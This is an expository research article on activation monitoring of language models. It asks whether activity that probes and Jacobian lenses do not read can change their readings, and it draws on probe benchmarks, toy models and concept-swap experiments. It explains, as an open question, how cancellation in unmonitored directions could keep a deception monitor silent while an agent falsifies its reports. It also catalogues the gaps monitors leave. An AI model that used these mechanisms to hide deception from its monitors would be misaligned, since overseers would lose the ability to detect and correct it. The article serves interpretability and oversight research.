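# Can a language model steer its monitored representations from unmonitored ones?

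## What an activation monitor reads and what it misses

Activation monitoring checks a language model by measuring what happens inside it while it runs, as well as reading the text it writes. The model computes a very large number of intermediate values between input and output. A monitoring tool converts some of these into something a person or a program can act on, such as a score for how deceptive the current answer looks or a short list of words the model is disposed to say. Researchers build these tools because a model can do part of its reasoning without writing it down, and the reasoning it does write down does not always match what it computed.

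Every activation monitor reads only part of a model's internal activity. Can the unread part change what the monitor shows, and could a model make use of this?

Suppose an AI agent runs tests, gets bad results and reports good ones. A linear probe, the simplest kind of monitor, scores the agent's internal activity for deception, and the score stays below the alarm threshold throughout. The probe may simply have failed to detect the deception, or activity that the probe does not read may have pushed the score down.

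Activation monitors often miss what they are meant to detect. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by tool-using agents, includes a probe for falsification with an AUROC of 0.979, which means that a random positive example outscores a random negative one about 98 times in 100. Yet at a threshold that lets 2% of neutral turns raise a false alarm, the probe caught only 56.8% of the falsifying runs, and at 1% it caught 18.9%. The runs came from Google's Gemini, while the probe scored the activations of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, on a replay of the text. Gemini could affect the score only through the words it wrote, so none of these misses can have come from a deceiving model steering its own readings. A probe that doesn't fire is therefore weak evidence of honesty and, on its own, no evidence of steering.

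### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has a position in the sequence. At every position the model holds a vector h, usually with several thousand coordinates, and passes it up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update F and adds it:

h_next = h + F(h)

The running total is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one position is an activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel. The layers do all the processing and pass their results to one another only through the stream. Inside a layer, attention heads carry information from earlier positions to later ones, and MLP blocks work on each position separately.

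The stream has room for many such messages. An attention head often works in only 64 or 128 dimensions, so different components can use different subspaces without interfering with each other. A component's output also stays in the stream until something else removes it. Information present at layer 10 in a direction that no monitor reads can therefore still be available to a component at layer 30.

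The residual stream has no natural axes. If you rotate it and rotate every matrix that touches it to match, the model behaves exactly as before. It therefore makes more sense to describe a monitor by the directions it reads, at particular layers and positions, than by coordinates. The monitored component of an activation is the part that determines the tool's output, or reading. The unmonitored component is the rest, which can change without changing the current reading. The boundary between them depends on the tool, and it is hard to draw for one of the tools below.

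### Linear probes

For a linear probe the line is easy to draw. The probe scores an activation by a weighted sum of its coordinates:

s(h) = w·h + b

Here w is a vector of weights as long as h, and b is a constant. The weights come from labelled examples. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, follow a method from earlier work. They feed Google's Gemma 2 9B a simple factual statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as though the model had written it. They do this once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one. They record the residual stream at layer 20 for each token of the statement, drop the last five tokens, average the rest, and fit a logistic regression that tells the two instructions apart. Dropping the last tokens keeps the classifier from learning whether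 the statement turns out to be true, but it can still learn the effect of the instruction, which they interpret as intent to deceive.

Adding a vector u to the activation h changes the score by w·u. If u is orthogonal to w, the score doesn't change, however large u is. In a d-dimensional stream, the activation can therefore move in d − 1 dimensions without changing the score. The monitored component is the projection of h onto w, which is (w·h / w·w) w, and the unmonitored component is the rest of h. A monitor that averages over tokens also misses some changes in the score itself. Averaging the scores gives the same result as scoring the average activation, and either way a rise at one token cancels an equal fall at another.

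This matters because not everything about deception lies along w. Across ten deception datasets, the default probe of Natarajan and colleagues had a mean AUC (the same measure as AUROC) of 0.689. On one dataset, where the model is pressured to lie about facts it knows, the AUC was 0.374, so the probe more often than not ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. A probe built from a different pair of instructions, about dishonesty under pressure, reached 0.697 on the same data. When they trained a probe on part of each dataset and tested it on the rest, the AUC was at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. A probe trained and tested on one dataset may pick up quirks of that dataset, so these last scores are an upper bound. Still, the activations nearly always contained a readable difference between honest and deceptive answers, and the generic w mostly pointed in a different direction.

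In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) counted the directions that predict whether a text is deceptive. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained a new probe on what was left, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. They found about 20 directions in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and nearly 100 in two larger models. It is probably an overstatement to say that these directions encode deception. The deceptive texts were arguments for wrong exam answers, which the models wrote on instruction, and a direction can predict the label by tracking something correlated with it. Still, the result is a problem for a monitor that uses a single probe, because plenty of information about the label remains after the one direction w that it reads is removed.

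### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

A probe answers one question that somebody chose beforehand. Lenses are more open-ended, in that they produce a ranked list of words from the model's own vocabulary. They borrow the last step of the model, which normalises the final activation and multiplies it by a fixed matrix W_U, the unembedding, to get one score per token. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities. The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this last step to an activation from the middle of the model:

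softmax(W_U norm(h))

The logit lens applies the last layer's decoder to earlier layers, in effect treating all the remaining layers as if they added nothing. This works reasonably well on GPT-2. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that on some other models, the top word in more than half of the layers is often just the input token. One cause is drift, meaning that a model can represent the same thing differently at different depths, so a decoder for the last layer misreads the earlier ones.

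Their tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix A_l and offset b_l for each layer l, and reads softmax(W_U norm(A_l h + b_l)). They train A_l and b_l to bring this reading as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The tuned lens is much better at predicting what the model will say, but this is a drawback for a monitor because it can obscure the intermediate steps. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) tested the lenses on a question that the model answers with "red" through the intermediate step "Mars". The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the model's depth onwards and barely showed "Mars".

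The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic developed, starts from a different question. If this activation changed very slightly, what would the model become more likely to say, now or later? On a single prompt the answer is a Jacobian, a table of derivatives. It gives, for each coordinate of h at layer l and position t, how much a small change there moves each coordinate of the final activation at some position t′. They then take the average:

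J_l = E[ ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_l,t ]

The average runs over the starting position t, over all positions t′ from t onwards, and over a thousand prompts that resemble pretraining text. The result is one square matrix per layer, and the reading is

softmax(W_U norm(J_l h))

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from one prompt mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with the concept's specific role in that prompt. In a question about how many legs a spider has, a bit more "spider" pushes the model towards "eight", which it wouldn't do in most other text. Over a thousand unrelated prompts, these prompt-specific effects should largely average out, leaving the general tendency.

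Counting later positions helps too. Neel Nanda's *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's request, gives the example of the name Michael Jordan, after which "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but likely to appear later. Nanda also argues that derivatives should do better than the tuned lens's regression, because a regression picks up whatever tends to accompany a concept by the last layer, including things that later layers have yet to compute. A derivative concerns an infinitesimal change, which is too small to trigger that later processing, so it stays closer to what the activation currently holds.

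The explainer *J-Space* (2026), on Hugging Face, shows the difference between the logit lens and the J-lens on Google's small Gemma 3 4B, which has 34 layers. When the model reads a sentence about the animal that spins webs, the logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24, then shows "legs" and "claws".

The J-lens also misses parts of concepts that have no one-token name, because it has only one vector per token. "Blackmail", for example, appears as "black", and a person has to guess the rest. Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and to produce false positives. Nanda's group reproduced some of the results on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B but could not reproduce the poetry and arithmetic results, possibly because of their own error or because the model is weaker.

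A more telling case for a monitor is one in which the model plainly uses information that the lens doesn't show. Gurnee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a passage with lines of fixed width. The model broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some kind of character count, yet no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings anywhere in the prompt. When they asked for the line length outright, numbers appeared at twenty positions. They cite this sort of routine processing as one reason why monitoring the J-lens may not be enough. The J-lens might also miss misbehaviour that training has made habitual.

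### The J-space

Each row of the matrix W_U J_l is a J-lens vector, a direction in the stream that belongs to one token. Apart from the normalisation, a token's score is the inner product of its vector with h, so the J-lens is something like a bank of linear probes, one for every token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, and the J-lens vectors can span the whole space. In that case only the zero vector is orthogonal to all of them, so we can't find an unmonitored component as before, by taking whatever is orthogonal to the probes. Any change in the direction of h changes some token's score.

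In practice, though, people look at the top of the list, and only a few J-lens vectors are strongly active at a time. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of activations that are weighted sums of at most k J-lens vectors, with nonnegative weights and k typically no more than 25. The J-space component of an activation is the nearest point in that set, which they approximate with a fitting algorithm. The remainder after the fit counts as outside the J-space.

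A toy example shows how this differs from an orthogonal complement. The stream has two dimensions, the vocabulary has three tokens with vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1), and k is 1. The vectors span the plane, but the J-space consists of only three rays from the origin. The activation (3, 1) is closest to the first ray, at the point (3, 0), which leaves a remainder of (0, 1). The activation (1, 3) is closest to the second ray, at (0, 3), which leaves a remainder of (1, 0). So the direction (1, 0) belongs to the J-space component of one activation and to the remainder of the other. The remainder (0, 1) is also a J-lens vector, and the lens gives its token a positive score.

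The remainder is "outside the J-space" only in the sense that no short list of words accounts for it. The phrase does not refer to a fixed set of directions, and the remainder is still visible to the J-lens because, in a real model, it adds a little to a great many scores.

That remainder is most of the activation. Gurnee and colleagues added J-lens vectors until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction did, typically at around 25 vectors. After subtracting what an equal number of random directions explained, these vectors never explained more than 10% of the activations' variance. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes this as less than a tenth of the model's overall activity. The figure is a share of variance, and *J-Space* points out that it is neither a share of the model's dimensions nor an amount of information.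 A component can account for little variance and still have large effects, and experiments that alter each part separately suggest that the J-lens component does.

Some of the other 90% is grammar and bookkeeping. Gurnee and colleagues looked at a large catalogue of features from a separate method, and most of those outside the J-space were low-level syntactic features. But they also recorded the model's representations of particular concepts by asking it to talk about each one, and split those representations in the same way. Only 6 to 7% of the variance fell inside the J-space, so most of what the model represents about a concept, measured by variance, is in the part that the word list leaves out.

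Depth also limits what the J-lens can read. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space carries coherent content from roughly 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. Below that range the readings are mostly noise, and above it they become predictions of the next token. To test whether the lower boundary reflects a change in the model or just a failure of the lens, the researchers fed in blends of two country names and tracked the activation without using the lens. In the early layers the activation varied in proportion to the blend, but from about 38% onwards it switched abruptly to one country or the other. Something in the model does seem to change at that depth, although the early layers may still hold content in a form that the J-lens cannot read. Either way, a monitor that relies on the lens misses roughly the first third of the model.

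### What "steer" can mean

Whether a model can steer its monitored representations from unmonitored ones involves at least three questions that need different evidence.

Influence is any causal effect of the unmonitored component on a later reading, whether intended or not. Influence in this loose sense certainly exists, because the J-lens finds next to nothing in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, so the words it shows in later layers must come from activity it did not read. The size of such effects and the routes they take remain open questions. To measure the effects, a researcher has to change only the unmonitored component, confirm that the current reading stays the same, let the model continue running, and compare the later reading with the one produced by a random change of the same size. Tracing the route requires a further step, such as clamping, which holds chosen coordinates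 at the values they had in an unaltered run.

Activation control is a model's ability to move a reading towards a requested value while it does another task. When Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying out a sentence about a painting, "orange" rose to the top of the J-lens list. The words "citrus fruits" in the instruction may have been enough to cause this, because in their broader tests, mentioning a concept put it into the readings nearly as often as an instruction to focus on it. A convincing test therefore needs a comparison prompt that names the concept but gives no instruction about it, and the model must still do the other task properly. Even a clear success would not show that the control ran through the unmonitored component. Showing that would take the same interventions as showing influence.

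Concealment is a reading that looks harmless while the behaviour it was meant to detect continues. Identifying it requires both the reading and an independent record of what the model did in the same run. An ordinary miss also fits this description, and the falsification probe missed about four runs in five at its strict threshold. To attribute a low reading to steering, one would have to show that the same behaviour gives a high reading under other conditions, and that a change in the unmonitored component causes the difference. For the agent with the falsified test results, this would require a second run in which only the unmonitored component differs, the falsified write-up comes out the same, and the alarm goes off. It would still be unclear whether the model had done this deliberately or training had produced it without giving the model the ability to do it on request.

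## How unmonitored activity changes later readings

Take a monitor that reads a fixed set of directions in the residual stream, such as one linear probe or a few dozen of them. Let P be the matrix that projects an activation h onto those directions, and let I be the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Then

m = Ph and u = (I − P)h

are the monitored and unmonitored components, and h = m + u. Applying P to both sides of the layer update, h′ = h + f(h), gives the next monitored component:

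m′ = m + P f(m + u)

The unmonitored component appears inside f, so it can change the next reading.

To see how much, hold m fixed and change u by a small amount δ. To first order, m′ changes by

P J_f (I − P) δ

where J_f is the Jacobian of f at the current activation. The matrix P J_f (I − P) is the coupling term. Going from right to left, it takes a change in the unread directions, works out what the layer does with it, and keeps only the part that lands in the directions the monitor reads. Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, belong to a line of work that treats depth as time and gives each layer's nonlinear update a local linear description of this kind. The description is local because J_f differs from one activation to the next.

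Unmonitored activity therefore has no influence on the next reading only if the coupling term is zero at every reachable state, meaning every activation that some actual input can produce. A zero at one activation isn't enough, and neither is a zero on average. Nor is a zero at one layer. Over two layers with Jacobians J₁ and J₂, the effect of δ on the reading is

[P J₁ (I − P) + P J₂ (I − P) + P J₂ J₁ (I − P)] δ

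and the last term includes activity that the first layer merely moves around within the unmonitored component and the second layer brings into view.

For the J-lens there is a further complication, because its vectors differ from layer to layer. If the next layer's monitor uses a different projection P′, some of u can enter the reading even when the layer adds nothing at all, because P′u need not be zero. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared J-lens vectors with logit-lens vectors, which are the same at every layer. From about 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5, their cosine similarity climbed from near zero to around 0.7 over roughly a fifth of the model's depth. Some words may thus appear in the lens because the lens has turned towards content that was already there. (The J-space isn't a fixed set of directions,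 so the split into m and u applies to it only after one has chosen which J-lens vectors to follow.)

Ordinary training gives no reason to expect zero coupling, although a network could conceivably be built to have it. Pretraining rewards good next-token predictions, and researchers usually choose the monitored directions after it has finished. For one probe in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, zero coupling would require 4,095 derivatives to vanish at every reachable state. It would also make the probe close to useless. If u never affected m, each reading would depend only on earlier monitored components, and ultimately on the projections of the input token embeddings. A deception probe's reading would then have to be computed from a single number per token. A probe that tracks anything complicated almost certainly gets its information from activity it does not read.

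### Delayed visibility and cancellation

Influence of this kind can either expose a behaviour or hide it. A toy model with three coordinates (m, u, v) shows both. The monitor reads only m and raises an alarm at 0.8. The behaviour it should detect, say the amount of falsification in an agent's report, equals u. Each layer leaves u and v as they are and updates m by

m′ = m + 0.5u − 0.5v

so the coupling term is the row (0.5, −0.5).

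If the initial state is (0, 2, 0), the first reading is 0, so the monitor raises no alarm even though the behaviour is already fully determined. The next reading is 1, which triggers the alarm. In this case of delayed visibility, the monitor missed the behaviour at one layer but would have caught it at the next.

If we now start from (0, 2, 2), the next reading is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, while the behaviour is still 2. This cancellation keeps the reading at 0 at every later layer because u and v don't change, so monitoring more layers won't help. Resetting v to 0 would bring the alarm back without changing the behaviour.

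| Starting v | Readings at successive layers | Behaviour | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 2 | one layer later |
| 1 | 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 2 | two layers later |
| 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 2 | never |

In the middle row, the cancellation is imperfect, so it only delays the alarm. After n layers the reading is n(2 − v)/2, so any v below 2 sets off the alarm if the model is deep enough. This assumes that u and v stay constant, but a real network could recompute v at each layer as the reading changes, or drop u before it becomes visible.

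A real activation has many dimensions in which cancellation can occur. With one probe in a d-dimensional stream, the coupling term is effectively one row of d − 1 numbers, and a change in u has no first-order effect on the next reading whenever its inner product with that row is zero. Such changes form a subspace of at least d − 2 dimensions. It is harder to explain why a model would produce the right amount of v whenever it produces u. In the toy model, somebody set v by hand. In a language model, v might have an innocent source, such as the fact that a passage is fiction, which could reasonably lower a deception score. The coupling term is the same in all three rows of the table, so measuring it can't show which row applies.

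### What averaging hides

Researchers often summarise influence by averaging sensitivity over many contexts, but positive and negative effects can cancel in the average. Suppose v is 0 and the sensitivity of the next reading to u is +1 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, instead of 0.5 everywhere. With u = 2, the next reading is 2 in half the contexts and −2 in the other half. The average sensitivity is zero, even though u moves the reading by two units in every context. Averaging the squared sensitivity gives 1, which reveals the effect.

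The J-lens is computed from an average Jacobian. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026), which applies the lens to models that reuse their layers, notes that averaging leaves a matrix with no position index. A direction that meant roughly "give the opposite answer" would raise the probability of "yes" in some contexts and lower it in others, so it would contribute little to the J-lens vector for "yes", even though it might decide the answer in each case.

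Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, worked out what the average does measure. A Jacobian at one activation is only a local slope. If activations followed a Gaussian distribution, the average of these slopes would exactly equal the slope of the best linear fit:

E[J_f(h)] = Cov(f(h), h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Here f is the whole map from an intermediate activation to the average of the present and future final activations. For non-Gaussian distributions, the two sides differ by an amount that depends on how the output covaries with the departure from a Gaussian. Even the best linear fit misses curvature. For example, if the update is m′ = m + u², with u distributed symmetrically around zero, the local slope is 2u, which is +1 at u = 0.5 and −1 at u = −0.5. The average slope is zero and the best-fitting line is flat, even though the reading depends on u.

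Yan and colleagues also found that, in Alibaba's open model Qwen3-8B, a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the squared size of the Jacobians. Some of these pairs link a position to itself or its near neighbours, and others involve a few positions that affect, or depend on, many others. When they built the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs, it showed the right intermediate concept in its top ten at an average of 22.1 places per prompt, up from 18.7. With only the top 1%, the average fell to 16.5. So the plain average seems to dilute some of the signal, but this experiment doesn't show that opposite signs are the reason.

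Gurnee and colleagues found the lens fairly insensitive to how the Jacobians are averaged. The Jacobians of individual samples were sometimes heavy-tailed, but the mean and median gave similar results, and a lens built from only ten prompts outperformed the logit lens and the tuned lens. This is good evidence that the lens doesn't depend on a few unusual prompts. It is much weaker evidence against cancellation, because effects of opposite sign average to zero as reliably over a thousand prompts as over ten.

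### Routes through the MLP layers

An MLP block consists of neurons, each with input weights a, a nonlinear function σ and output weights b. If we leave out gating and normalisation, the block computes

f(h) = Σ σ(a·h) b

summed over its neurons, and its coupling term is

Σ σ′(a·h) (Pb) ((I − P)a)ᵀ

A neuron contributes when some of its input comes from unmonitored directions, some of its output goes to monitored ones, and its current input lies where σ has a nonzero slope. The last condition depends on the context, so the same neuron can link the two components on one prompt and not on another. Normalisation also links them, because transformers rescale the activation before each block. A large u therefore shrinks the m that the block receives, which changes the response of even a neuron whose input weights lie entirely in the monitored directions.

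Gurnee and colleagues traced how Sonnet 4.5 computes (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, using a graph whose nodes are J-lens vectors plus one remainder node at each site for everything else. The intermediate result, 21, appears in the lens already computed. Its node receives some input from a "seventeen" node and from the remainder at the "17" token, but none from the 4. Swapping the J-lens coordinates of 4 or 17 for those of another number had essentially no effect on the answer, but swapping those of 21 for those of 63 made 133 the top prediction, which is 63 × 2 + 7.

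The first addition therefore seems to happen outside the J-space, before its result becomes readable and feeds the rest of the calculation. This is an example of delayed visibility in a real model. The graph is only a partial account because most of the influence on the output ran through the remainder nodes. The decomposition into J-lens vectors also isn't unique. But the exchanges provide a test of the same claim that doesn't rely on the graph's edges, and their results agree with it.

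The researchers measured how strongly MLP blocks respond to content in the J-space. They fed single directions of equal length into the next block and measured the size of the output, scaled so that a random direction scores 1. J-lens vectors scored about 1 in the early layers, rose to roughly 10 in the middle of the model, and fell again near the end. The output directions of individual neurons stayed near 1 throughout. The researchers call this measure approximate because a direction fed in by itself may have a different effect from the same direction in a full activation.

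This tenfold amplification applies to content that is already monitored, so it doesn't measure the coupling term, which describes how unmonitored content enters the J-space. But it means that a small leak into the J-space could have large consequences. Neuron weights are more relevant to the coupling. Neurons' output weights align with J-space directions more than chance would predict, especially in the later part of the J-space's range. Their input weights do too, mainly in the earlier part. These results don't match each neuron's input weights with its own output weights, so they don't show how large the coupling is.

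Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long raise another problem in their part of Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The J-lens selects directions that have large effects on the output, so we should expect those directions to look unusually influential. Gurnee and colleagues saw the same pattern in features from a separately trained dictionary, but they sorted those features by how sharply the lens reads them, so the objection still applies.

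Content can also bypass the shared directions. In the same collection by Dehaene and colleagues, Neel Nanda suggests that when a circuit reads a concept from only one other circuit, the two may not use the concept's usual direction. Information could then travel through several layers of the unmonitored component before anything turned it into a readable word.

### Routes through attention heads

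Through attention heads, unmonitored activity at one position can change the reading at another. A head's output at position t is

Σ α_ts W_OV h_s

where s runs over the positions up to t, α_ts is the weight the head gives to position s, and W_OV is the matrix that determines what it copies. Unmonitored activity can enter a later reading through either factor. W_OV can turn part of u at position s into something the monitor reads at position t. Or u can change the weights α_ts, so that the head copies from a different place. In the second case everything it copies may have been visible all along, and only the choice of what to copy was hidden.

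Gurnee and colleagues looked for heads that specialise in copying J-space content. They scored each head on how strongly it transmits J-lens vectors and how well it keeps them distinct, ranked the heads on both scores, and kept the top 1% by the worse of the two ranks. When they set the output of these "broadcast heads" to zero, 67% of the lens's original top 25 words stayed in the top 25 at the most affected layers, compared with 86% when they removed the same number of random heads from the same layers.

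The effect on ordinary behaviour was much smaller. The model's top next-token prediction changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% when the intervention was on random heads. So an intervention can replace about a third of the words in a reading while the model still predicts nearly the same text. Behaviour that relies on the J-space did get worse. The model's success rate at reporting an implanted concept when asked fell from 0.54 to 0.09.

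This is good evidence that a reading depends on what heads bring in from other positions. It isn't direct evidence that the heads bring in unmonitored content, since the researchers chose them for how faithfully they copy J-lens vectors. Butlin and his co-authors (in Dehaene and colleagues) add that the scores are averages, so the heads may carry only fragments of the J-space or copy it imperfectly.

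Some newer models have a store that a monitor of the residual stream leaves out entirely. Mamba models carry a recurrent state from token to token, updated by a rule of the form

s_t = A s_{t−1} + B x_t

where x_t is the current input to the block and A and B can depend on it. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, built a J-lens for this state and tested it on problems with known intermediate concepts. On a recovery scale from 0 to 1, the state lens for Mamba-2 scored 0.795 on order-of-operations problems, against 0.460 for the lens on the residual stream. On correcting typos it scored 0.706 against 0.303. Adding the two readings together beat the residual lens on at least five of six kinds of task in all four Mamba models.

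They also gave the models long lists of words. Earlier words could remain readable in the recurrent state while their visibility in the residual stream changed, though information did not consistently move from one to the other. The recurrent state is a separate memory that a monitor of the residual stream doesn't read, and its contents can affect the stream many tokens later. NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5, which mixes Mamba-2 layers with attention, has both a recurrent state and the usual key-value cache for attention, so even a monitor that reads both the stream and the recurrent state misses the cache.

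### The argument from the early layers

J-space is nearly empty in the early layers of Sonnet 4.5. Even without measuring heads or neurons, this implies that unmonitored activity has some influence on later readings. In the formula, m is close to zero in those layers, so m′ ≈ P f(u).

The early J-space does contain something when the input names a concept outright. In the researchers' experiment with blended country names, unblended names began to appear in the J-lens after only a few layers. The argument is stronger for concepts the model has to work out. When Claude Opus 4.5 solved the same arithmetic problem, 21, 42 and 49 were all absent from the J-space through about the first third of the model, and 21 was the first to reach the top of the list, around 71% of the way through.

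Still, the lens may simply fail in the early layers. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that it might do so because these layers are far from the final one. Yan and colleagues provide some support for this explanation in Qwen3-8B, where the errors from curvature and from non-Gaussian activations both grew with distance from the output.

A possible failure of the lens barely weakens the claim that unmonitored activity can determine what the tool later shows, because activity the lens fails to read is still unmonitored. It does more to weaken the idea that the model starts with content it can't put into words and later converts it into content it can, because the model may have been able to put that content into words all along. The results with blended names still suggest that the model's own processing changes, since the sharp switch appeared without the lens.

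In the same experiment, the early activations for the most ambiguous blends lay about halfway between the two countries. Around the middle of the model, the J-space component had settled on one country in most trials, while much of the remainder was still in between. Whatever resolves the ambiguity seems to act at least as quickly on the readable component as on the rest, which complicates the idea that the unread component settles first and then determines the readable one.

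What causes a representation to enter the J-space is still unknown, as Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, but the task clearly matters. They gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, but words naming that part of speech never appeared in the lens. When they asked which part of speech came next, such words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The question changed what the lens could read, but the experiment doesn't show how. The question's words may have entered the J-space first and caused the label to enter, or activity that the lens never showed may have selected the label.

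## What happens when each part is altered separately

Comparing lens readings across tasks can show when a word becomes readable, but not which part of the activation caused this. To find out, researchers change one part, leave the rest alone and let the model finish its run.

The basic operation is a swap. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answers 8, and "spider" appears in the J-lens along the way. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant". They took the J-lens vectors of the two words and placed them side by side as the columns of a matrix V. Then they calculated how much of each vector the activation h contains:

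c = V⁺h

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, which finds the best-fitting pair of amounts even when the vectors are not at right angles. Finally, they exchanged the two amounts and wrote the result back into the residual stream:

h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

where σ switches the two entries of c. With the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the activation (3, 1, 5), for example, c is (3, 1) and the new activation is (1, 3, 5). The 5 stays because it is at right angles to both vectors. When the researchers made the spider–ant swap at every token position, the model answered 6.

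The same swap was tested on 50 "two-hop" prompts, where the model has to work out an unstated concept (as with the spider) before it can answer. The answer changed to the one that fitted the new concept in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the concepts took effect a median of about 17 percent earlier in the model's depth than swapping the answers themselves. This suggests that the concept swap doesn't work by inserting the new answer directly. If it did, because the "spider" vector contained a little of "8", both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

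### Swapping one part at a time

These swaps change only J-lens vectors, so they don't show what the rest of the activation contributes. To test that, the researchers needed a representation of each concept that didn't come from the lens. For a prompt whose unstated concept is China, for example, they gathered other prompts that refer to China indirectly, with different clues and different questions about it. They averaged the activations and subtracted the average over all the concepts in the test. They then split the resulting vector into a weighted sum of 25 J-lens vectors (the J-space part) and a remainder. The J-space part typically explained 10–15% of the variance.

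After splitting the vectors for China and France this way, they swapped only the J-space parts, or only the remainders, and checked whether the model gave the answer for France. They did this on 90 two-hop prompts.

They ran a similar test on verbal report, in which the model thinks of an item from a category such as sports and then names it. They used the concept vectors mentioned earlier, which come from asking the model to talk about each concept, and 16 J-lens vectors for the J-space part.

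In both tests, the researchers also ran the remainder swap with the relevant J-lens coordinates clamped to their unaltered values. In the two-hop test, they clamped the coordinates of the words in the original concept's J-space part and of the word that names the concept. The clamp prevents the remainder from acting through those coordinates but leaves any other route open.

| Test | What counts as success | Raw J-lens vectors | J-space part | Remainder | Remainder, clamped |
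|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-hop reasoning | The answer for the new concept ranks first | 60% | 61% | 28% | 6% |
| Verbal report | The new item reaches the top five | 88% | 59% | 5% | 0% |

The two rows use different success criteria, so their percentages aren't comparable. Within each row, altering the J-space part had a far larger effect than altering the remainder, even though the remainder accounted for most of the variance.

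The comparison is slightly less lopsided than it looks. In the verbal-report test, the researchers rescaled every change to the same size, so the result measures the effect per unit of length. A J-space part with 6–7% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so rescaling makes it almost four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as in an ordinary run.

Another experiment largely resolves this worry. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, injected one part of a concept vector while the model read the user's message, and asked what it noticed. The J-space part produced correct reports nearly as often as the raw J-lens vector. The remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength, and almost none when they added the clamp.

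### What the clamp shows

The fall from 28% to 6% under the clamp is direct evidence that content outside the J-space can change the J-space. If inserting the new remainder had not changed the clamped coordinates, holding them at their values from the unaltered run would have made no difference. The clamp did make a difference, so the remainder must have changed those coordinates, and that change must have helped to change the answer. With 90 prompts, the 95% intervals run from about 20% to 38% without the clamp and from about 2% to 12% with it, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

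How the remainder moved the coordinates is less clear. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that later layers may recompute the concept from the injected remainder and write it into the J-space, which would mean the coupling term is nonzero. But the remainder for France may not be orthogonal to every J-lens vector associated with China, so inserting it could shift some of the coordinates immediately, before any layer has processed it. The clamp blocks both effects and so can't distinguish them, but comparing a lens reading taken right after the swap with one taken a few layers later could.

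The 6% is also a poor estimate of the effect the remainder could have without the J-space. Besides blocking a route, the clamp keeps the original concept, China, in the J-space. Later layers therefore receive China from the J-space and France from the remainder, and China may override France. If the J-space contained neither country, the remainder might have a larger effect.

In these tests, the influence would help a monitor. The remainder for France apparently made the J-space more French, so content from outside the reading moved into it. Concealment would require the remainder to push the reading away from what the model is doing, and neither test measured that.

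The swap shows that a signal can travel from one part to the other, but it doesn't show that the model uses this route deliberately, because the researchers chose the new concept, built its vector and decided how strongly to insert it. In an ordinary run, the J-space part and the remainder arise from the same text and presumably agree. To steer its own readings, a model would have to make the two parts disagree, choose the right direction and size for the change, and still do its task.

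### Behaviour that bypasses the reading

Concealment depends equally on whether behaviour can stay the same when the reading changes. Gurnee and colleagues tested this with eight short passages whose language was obvious but never stated. For a Spanish passage, for example, they swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space across the tokens of the question that followed.

After "Spanish" was replaced with "French" in the J-space, the model said that the Spanish passage was in French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, and when asked for the currency before the euro, it answered the franc instead of the peseta. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and detected a French sentence inserted into the text. Across the eight passages, the report and inference answers followed the swap in essentially every trial,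 while continuation and detection hardly changed.

Before the swap, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all four tasks, so a monitor would have seen the same word whether or not the model was using it for the task. After the swap, a monitor would have seen "French" while the model wrote Spanish.

This experiment has a gap because the researchers altered the question tokens but not the passage. The model could have continued in Spanish by attending directly to the passage, where the J-space still held the right language. That would bypass the altered reading, but not necessarily the J-space as a whole.

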